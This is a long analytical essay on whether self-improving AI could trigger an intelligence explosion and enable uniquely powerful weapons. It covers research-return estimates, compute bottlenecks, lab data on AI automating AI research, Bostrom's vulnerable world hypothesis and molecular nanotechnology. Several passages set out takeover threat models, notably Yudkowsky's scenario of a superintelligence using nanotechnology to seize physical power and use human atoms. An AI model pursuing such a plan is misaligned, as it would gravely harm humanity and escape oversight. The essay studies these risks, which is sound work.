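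The example assumes that everyone takes part, and that people who are already brilliant gain as much as everybody else. Drugs and stimulation may well help brilliant people less. Selection would not reach everyone, because it requires IVF, and Branwen doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use it. If one person in ten gained 15 points, the group above the old mark would grow about fivefold. The example also assumes that the normal curve still holds at the extremes, where there are too few people to check.

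IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so a gain of 15 points took around 50 years. By the arithmetic above, many countries should have ended up with far more geniuses. The psychologist James Flynn noticed in 1987 that this had not happened, and concluded that the tests measured something only loosely connected with intelligence. Perhaps a genetic gain in scores would reflect a more real increase in intelligence than a gain from schooling and nutrition. But without a count of inventions, higher scores are weak evidence that people would invent more.

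Nearly all of the 10.8 million would also be no more intelligent than some people who have already lived. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and on a normal curve the most intelligent of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. After the treatment, only around 50 of the eight billion would exceed that, and no test could identify them. The growth premise depends on people like those 50, and on their being far ahead. The other ten million would matter mainly to the weak claim, since they could speed up weapons research.

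### One generation at a time

Good's argument about machines seems to work for people too. A participant in the discussion under *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person", so that ultraintelligent people produce even better people. Other participants objected that a clever person might lack the resources to create a cleverer one. Even someone far more intelligent than John von Neumann, the mathematician often cited as the quickest mind of his century, could not find the time to master every field.

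The loop is also slow. A forum comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Only then could that child help develop the next method, and the children enhanced by it would need another 20 to 25 years to become researchers. If selection added 6 points per generation, scores would rise more slowly than they did at the height of the Flynn effect, when they went up 7 or 8 points in 25 years without selection.

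In a 1998 reply to Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson also disputed the idea that an engineer who made herself 1 per cent smarter would find the next 1 per cent easier, and so accelerate without limit. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as the engineer gets smarter. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and extra years of study add less and less. Test scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more productive, yet progress in computer chips had only kept its old pace, because the chips had become harder to design. He added that a single gain in intelligence would give the economy a single jump, not permanently faster growth.

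His objection applies well to drugs and simple embryo selection, but less well to editing. Thousands of genetic variants have similar small effects, so an editor could make many improvements, each about as hard as the last. Iterated selection could also accumulate gains over many rounds before any child was born. With either technique, though, the enhanced people would still have to grow up and learn their subjects, and they would need a laboratory.

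Some supporters think the work is worth speeding up anyway. As the comment about delay acknowledges, the forum post had already argued that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still meaningfully reduce existential risk over a horizon of 40 to 50 years. Others dispute that cleverer people would make the world safer unless they also became morally better.

Selecting embryos for intelligence is unlikely to affect research before about 2050. A child from an embryo that parents choose in late 2026 would begin research around then. The first children of iterated selection would start in the mid-2050s even if they were born in 2033, the forecast date for the simpler step of making working eggs or sperm. AI developers can replace a model within months and copy the new one as soon as it is trained, and the forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI around 2028.

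## How fast self-improving machines could advance

Replacing models quickly does not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion. Hanson's objection about enhanced engineers applies to machines too, because a more capable successor also faces harder problems. Growth speeds up only if the machines' ability to do research rises faster than the difficulty of the research.

### The growth model

Economists who study this question mostly start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let L stand for research effort. Then

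growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when they work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1, but raises it by only about 40 per cent at λ = 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same number of researchers improve software half as fast once it is twice as good.

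While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. Now suppose that AI takes over all of the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same machines, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves; if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Writers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 because each doubling of effort then improves the software enough to supply more than the next doubling of effort.

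A small difference in r matters a lot. Take λ = 1 and suppose that the first doubling of software quality takes a year. If r is 1.25, then β is 0.8 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. The doubling times in years are 1, 0.87, 0.76 and so on. They add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than eight years.

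If r is 0.8, then β is 1.25 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.25). The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.19 years | 1 year | 0.87 years |
| Tenth doubling | 4.8 years | 1 year | 15 weeks |
| First ten doublings together (about a thousandfold gain) | 25 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
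| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 7.7 years |

No real process would keep doubling forever. Any task needs some minimum amount of computation, so there must be a best possible program for a given computer, and r would fall towards zero as software approached it. Training also takes time, so a developer whose training runs last three months cannot double the quality of its models every week unless the improvements also shorten the runs. This mathematical model is useful for the period before such limits slow progress, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

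A large jump is also possible when r is below 1. Suppose that AI takes over the research and immediately supplies 100 times as much effort as people did. With λ = 1, software would at first improve 100 times as fast. At r = 0.8 the pace would then decline, but it would take about 27 doublings to return to the old speed. If software had previously doubled once a year, those doublings would take only about five years. Duplicated effort would shrink the jump considerably, but the process could still leave human researchers far behind, even though economists would not call it an explosion.

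### What the estimates of r show

Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the work. If A grew steadily in that period, rising effort must have offset rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equalled β times the growth rate of A. This makes r equal to the growth rate of A divided by that of L.

In a simple example from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the efficiency of AI software rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort therefore made the software about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for progress to accelerate.

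Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had used much the same method in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares their range with an earlier estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and with later ones by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
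|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so it is unclear from the data whether the process would speed up or slow down.

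The main difficulty is measuring software progress. Two papers led by Hans Gundlach used different methods and reached very different estimates. In one, his team measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test had fallen, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found that efficiency tripled every year. In the other, his team retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They attributed most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more on larger computers, and the remaining gain was only about 9 per cent a year. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the first rate gives an r of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1. Tadepalli combines these rates with two others.

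Tadepalli also objects to representing all progress with one number. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from a computer on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each.

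Tadepalli measures capability by the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. This gives returns to research of 3.45 for capability, against 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to exceed 1. In a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs, both did in 49 per cent of 200,000 runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of runs.

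Capability here is the share of human research tasks that AI can also do, so it cannot rise above 100 per cent. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. An r above 1 is therefore direct evidence for a huge supply of researchers, which the weak claim depends on, but only indirect evidence for minds of higher quality than ours.

### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

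Yudkowsky posed the same question in 2013, before anyone had useful data on AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he called it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". It asks how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it uses its thinking to make larger, faster or better designed minds.

He looked for evidence in human evolution. Our brains are roughly four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the change took a few million years. If improvements to brains had quickly become harder to find, natural selection should have slowed drastically at some point, and he saw no sign that it did. The larger brains were also far more than four times as useful for tasks like building spacecraft. These gains came without cleverer apes using their added intelligence to redesign their own brains.

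His other main example was the computer chip. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a fairly steady pace while their own brains stayed the same. If the engineers had been programs running on those chips, each generation of chips would have let them work faster on the next.

Neither example settles the matter, and Yudkowsky did not think they did. He wanted people on each side to write down their return curves so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence. The evolutionary argument is probably the weaker of the two. Natural selection for intelligence may have strengthened as early humans came to depend on language and alliances, which would hide any increase in the difficulty of further gains. Even if the path from ape to human was easy, that is little evidence about how hard it would be to go beyond human intelligence.

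### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers who expect rapid self-improvement have never adequately supported their assumptions about growth. The hypothesis is that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and would give it very little credence without correspondingly strong evidence.

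One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of his paper, mentions drug and agricultural research, where spending has brought rapidly diminishing returns. Even a small decline in research productivity adds up if it recurs in every cycle of self-improvement.

The growth model already accounts for this objection through β, and a positive β doesn't by itself stop an explosion. For example, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. This implies an r of roughly 5, though bigger factories account for some of the gain. In agriculture, research effort rose steeply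 while yields rose slowly, which implies an r well below 1. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find in both fields. AI software seems to fall between them, with an r close to 1.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, because a process with several necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research as a whole would go only ten times as fast.

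A fixed human share of a tenth would halt an explosion in the strict sense, but a tenfold acceleration would still be enormous. The human share could also shrink, since developers have a strong incentive to automate whatever is slowing them down. In Tadepalli's calculation, it shrinks fast enough to keep human work from holding back progress, because each doubling of research effort raises the limit set by human work about 11-fold. That result depends on the assumption that long research tasks differ from short ones mainly in length, which is doubtful for tasks such as deciding what to study.

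Physical limits are the third difficulty. The shrinking of transistors has slowed because engineers cannot make them smaller than a few atoms, and large data centres need a great deal of electricity and cooling. These limits are a strong objection to the idea that hardware performance will keep doubling for ever. They are a weaker objection to an explosion driven by software, which by definition needs no better chips. The human brain also runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought with much less power than a data centre uses. Nobody knows how far beyond human level physics allows thought to go.

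### Whether scarce chips would stop it

Of the bottlenecks, economists disagree most about computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as many chips for experiments.

Whether this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, researchers can make up for having fewer chips by thinking more, for example to choose better experiments or find mistakes before running a program. If σ is near 0, adding researchers does little to speed up progress once all the chips are in use.

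Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ in two ways and got opposite results. In their baseline model, chips and researchers were strong substitutes, so self-improvement could plausibly accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. Their alternative model accounted for the rising number of chips needed each year to run an experiment at the scale of the largest current models. In that model, σ was close to 0, and more thinking achieved little without more chips. They had limited data on computing power and wages, and concluded that the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments at the largest scale.

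Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments every year. This argument assumes that small experiments reveal what researchers need to know. The study that retrained old models counts against that assumption, because an innovation that helps mainly on large computers may show almost no benefit in a small test. Researchers might still extrapolate from a series of small tests, as developers already do when they plan large training runs, but they would miss some ideas.

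The laboratories' behaviour suggests that chips are already scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra models for security reasons, which reduced the number of chips used for that work. Researchers working on other models soon used enough additional chips to offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so they evidently had experiments waiting.

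Still, a shortage of chips would only slow the process to the pace at which factories make them, which is fairly fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power developers used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Tadepalli's 49 per cent may be too high because it leaves out the chips needed for experiments, or too low because it leaves out the chance that AI could choose experiments much better than people do and get more from each one.

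### How much research AI does already

Until recently, people debating this had to rely on the history of human research. In 2026, the leading laboratories began publishing figures on what AI contributes to their own work.

Coding agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. Before June 2026, by OpenAI's count, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

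An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, so these figures are better evidence of how the work is organised than of how fast it advances. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning what to research. OpenAI itself expects the pace of progress to rise less than these measures do.

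Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published similar evidence in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI.

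People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower on their own projects, though the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since, and a follow-up pointed to a speed-up. But METR (2026) now considers this kind of trial unreliable, because some programmers refuse to take part or withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. The true gain is probably larger than the follow-up measured, but nobody knows by how much.

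In one objective test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Speeding up training code is a real part of AI research, but it is unusually convenient to test because a computer can score every attempt within minutes.

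### Solving problems and choosing them

AI does best on research whose results are easy to check, and its discoveries in mathematics and cryptography fit that pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far this extends to AI safety. They had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed a method, trained a model with it, measured the result and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests.

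The agents reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable, and their best methods beat those of the human researchers. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and the safety target, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

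The contest favoured the agents, which could keep testing long after a person's eight hours were up. But a developer could give them the same advantage in practice, since it can run as many copies as it has chips for. People had chosen the ten failures and the tests that measured them, which is a more serious limitation. In an earlier Anthropic project on supervising stronger models, agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. People had again picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

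Choosing which research problem to work on is harder to automate, because nobody can score the choice in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

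The test measures agreement with human experts, and a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right. Anthropic accepts this weakness because no better standard exists for such questions, and it chose pairs on which the experts mostly agreed. Some evidence is more favourable to the models. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude what to do next. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and the judge was another copy of Claude.

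AI may get better at judging the next step in an experiment before it gets better at judging which experiments deserve a year's work. Anthropic argues that weak judgement about which experiments to pursue would not stop the acceleration, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could choose the directions while AI did everything else. Progress would still be limited by the number of good directions people can think of, and in Tadepalli's model this sort of remaining human task eventually governs growth.

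### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were already greatly improving AI research, models should be getting better faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was too early for AI to have done much of the research. Epoch links the change to the spread of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more training by trial and error.

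In September 2026 Epoch put the trend since late 2024 at about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled that record within days. This 20-point rise in a year is faster than the trend and suggests a second acceleration, though two models are weak evidence of one, and developers were also using more chips.

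METR tried to separate these causes at one company, Anthropic, by spending eleven weeks examining its internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This doubling comes on top of the faster pace that began in 2024. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

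The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the deletions protected information that could speed up its competitors.

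*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a twofold gain in progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come partly from better software and partly from more chips. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go two and a half to three times as fast for total progress to double. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments does not change, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After some months at the faster pace, researchers have also used up more of the easier ideas, so further progress takes more labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up in labour of perhaps tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

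Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it was then observing, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, offering a guess of about fivefold. The dispute is about bottlenecks, because a larger required gain means that something other than labour is limiting progress more. If progress did double with a gain of around 12-fold, the bottlenecks are milder than Anthropic first thought.

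A doubling doesn't show that r is above 1, because any large addition of labour speeds up research for a while, whatever the value of r. In the model, r determines whether growth then accelerates further or fades. The next year or two should be more informative. If Anthropic keeps up the faster pace without adding chips more quickly, AI's contribution must keep growing to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strong diminishing returns so far.

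Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain compounds on the last, would produce superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that a result about well-defined tasks applies to all other tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six leading models, including the top two on its index, on its own everyday work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. According to Globaia's summary of the METR assessment, the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

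The companies expect that to change soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of that year.

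## Whether much more powerful weapons are possible

A machine that trained its own successors could invent a uniquely powerful weapon only if such a weapon is possible (the existence premise). Nobody can check every possible invention, so the arguments rely on models, analogies and a few candidate weapons.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

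The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. This is well short of extinction, which was Matheny's subject. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

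Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", supposes that physics had made nuclear bombs easy to build. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

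Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the unemployed physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it independently. Sooner or later extortionists, fanatics and curious people would have started destroying cities. Governments could hardly have prevented this by confiscating all the world's glass and metal.

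Szilard is equally clever in both versions of the story, which differ only in how easy nuclear weapons are to make. He could not have known in advance which version he was living in, and Bostrom concludes that we were lucky. The thought experiment shows that a world with easy nukes is conceivable, but not that a similar weapon is possible in ours. By Bostrom's count, only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than seventy years after Hiroshima.

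Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few extreme people bring it about | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | A "safe first strike", in which the side that attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
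| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that well-meaning users set off | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

Only Types 1 and 2a are about weapons. Type 1 covers weapons that are easier to make, and Type 2a covers inventions that defeat deterrence, such as the transparent ocean. Neither type requires a bigger explosion. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, weapons no more destructive than those of 1945 could bring down civilisation. Bostrom's hypothesis could therefore be true even if the existence premise, read literally, were false.

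A more harmful weapon can count as Type 1 even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

### What faster discovery changes

The urn helps separate the strong claim from the weak one. Suppose that humans can make 100 major discoveries, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a black ball, independently of the others. The chance that none is black is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one is black is about 9.5 per cent.

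If AI made the same discoveries in ten years instead of a hundred, the total risk would still be 9.5 per cent, because speed does not change the colour of a ball. The risk in each year would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, and there would be much less time to prepare. AI would make a discovery about every five weeks instead of once a year, so it would make 20 more while governments spent two years negotiating a treaty about one.

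Now suppose that the machines also made 100 discoveries that people would never have made, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being a black ball. The total risk would rise to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). This is the strong claim, and it is the only case in which smarter minds add black balls to the ones people would have drawn anyway.

The weak claim can still describe a real danger if faster research brings weapons forward more than defences. Bostrom treats a vulnerability as a period that begins with a discovery and may end when protection becomes affordable. In a hypothetical case, a weapon would arrive in 20 years at the old pace of research and a defence in 22, with a 1 per cent chance each month that somebody uses the weapon before the defence is ready. The table shows how faster research might change this case.

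| Case | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of use in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Year 20 | Year 22 | 21 per cent |
| Both arrive ten times sooner | Year 2 | Year 2.2 | 2 per cent |
| Factories hold up the defence | Year 2 | Year 7 | 45 per cent |

Faster discovery could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous without adding a single new weapon.

Bostrom suggests two additions to the simple urn. He would give the balls textures that offer clues to their colour, because if every colour were a complete surprise, nobody could choose to draw the protective balls first. He would also tie some balls together with string, since one invention often brings others with it. Links of this kind change the total risk, which would be only 0.1 per cent if a single unknown fact about nature decided the colour of all 100 balls at once.

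We can infer little about the odds from history. Suppose that people have already made 1,000 discoveries of this importance. If each had carried a 1 per cent risk of being a black ball, we would almost certainly have drawn one by now. At 0.1 per cent, we would have had a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one, so our survival is weak evidence against a risk that small. Future discoveries may also be more dangerous than past ones. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes.

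### Nanotechnology as the usual candidate

The weapon technology that writers most often suggest might surpass all existing ones is molecular nanotechnology, which includes the assemblers and replicators that worried Joy. Bostrom (2009) suggested that it might allow weapons that "dwarf both thermonuclear bombs and biowarfare agents". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still listed it among destructive technologies.

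In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in one of the seven works that Matheny cites, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how a superhuman mind could use nanotechnology to gain physical power quickly. To a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, a week would feel like more than 19,000 years, so waiting for human factories would be intolerably slow. It would look for what he calls "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world fast and on a large scale. Nanotechnology suits this purpose because its basic operations are quick and its raw materials, atoms, are everywhere.

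In Yudkowsky's illustration, the machine works out how proteins fold and has nanotechnology about a week later. He says this is just a way he happened to think of, and that he might find a better one with thousands of years to think. Since then, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has become very good at predicting the shapes of natural proteins, but this has not led to molecular factories. That is only modest evidence against him, because designing a new machine out of proteins is harder.

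Nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's chapter is mainly a means of production, and people die because the machine uses their atoms for something else. But a factory that could make almost anything could presumably make weapons. Yudkowsky also worries that attack takes less sophistication than defence, noting that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He warns, though, against assuming that a mind would do something just because it could. He calls this mistake the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", because a superintelligence's ability to bake a cheesecake the size of a city is no reason to expect it to bake one.

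The best argument that self-copying machines are possible is that living things already are such machines. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are in effect tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and every living cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions.

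Yudkowsky and Soares regard biology as a lower limit on what engineers could achieve. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful on its own, and it cannot start a design over. A giraffe's nerve from the brain to the throat, for example, runs down the neck and back up. Engineers can skip the intermediate steps, and their aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can. Proteins also hold their shape through weak forces, so machines made from something like diamond could be much stronger.

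Algae are better evidence that self-replicating machines are possible than that such machines would make powerful weapons. Algae have not covered the planet, because they run short of light and nutrients and other organisms eat them. An artificial replicator might have no natural predators, but it would still need energy and materials. Whether anyone could build one out of diamond is a separate question that was the subject of a famous dispute.

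Drexler's proposal depended on the assembler. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced a printed debate between Drexler and his best-known critic, Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. Smalley had argued in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", because real fingers are made of atoms and would be too fat for the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his assemblers would hold reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry.

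According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes. But he objected that known enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that living things that use them cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would not be biological and would not need water.

Supporters thought Drexler had won. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler, but the lack of a refutation did not show that the machines would work. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, and in 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency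 of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted in *K. Eric Drexler*, a collection of quotations).

The existence premise could hold whether Smalley or Drexler was right, but the case for it is much stronger if Drexler was, because a kind of machine that evolution never produced would then be possible. If Smalley was right, self-copying machines would have to resemble living cells, and the candidate weapon would be an engineered germ. That could still be a Type 1 vulnerability, but people thought of that kind of weapon long ago.

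### Weapons that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without naming a weapon, that we should not expect to foresee what a superintelligence would use against us, because past peoples could not foresee the weapons that defeated them. They write that a scientist in 1850 would have had great difficulty guessing many inventions of the next hundred years. According to a review in Lawfare, they reason similarly about machine minds, arguing that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed unattainable, but physics permitted them.

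The Spanish conquest of the Inca empire partly fits the argument. Kokotajlo (2020) describes how Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor with a volley of gunfire and took him hostage. The unfamiliar weapons probably confused and frightened his remaining forces. But the empire was also suffering from a civil war and a devastating plague, and the emperor had let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace.

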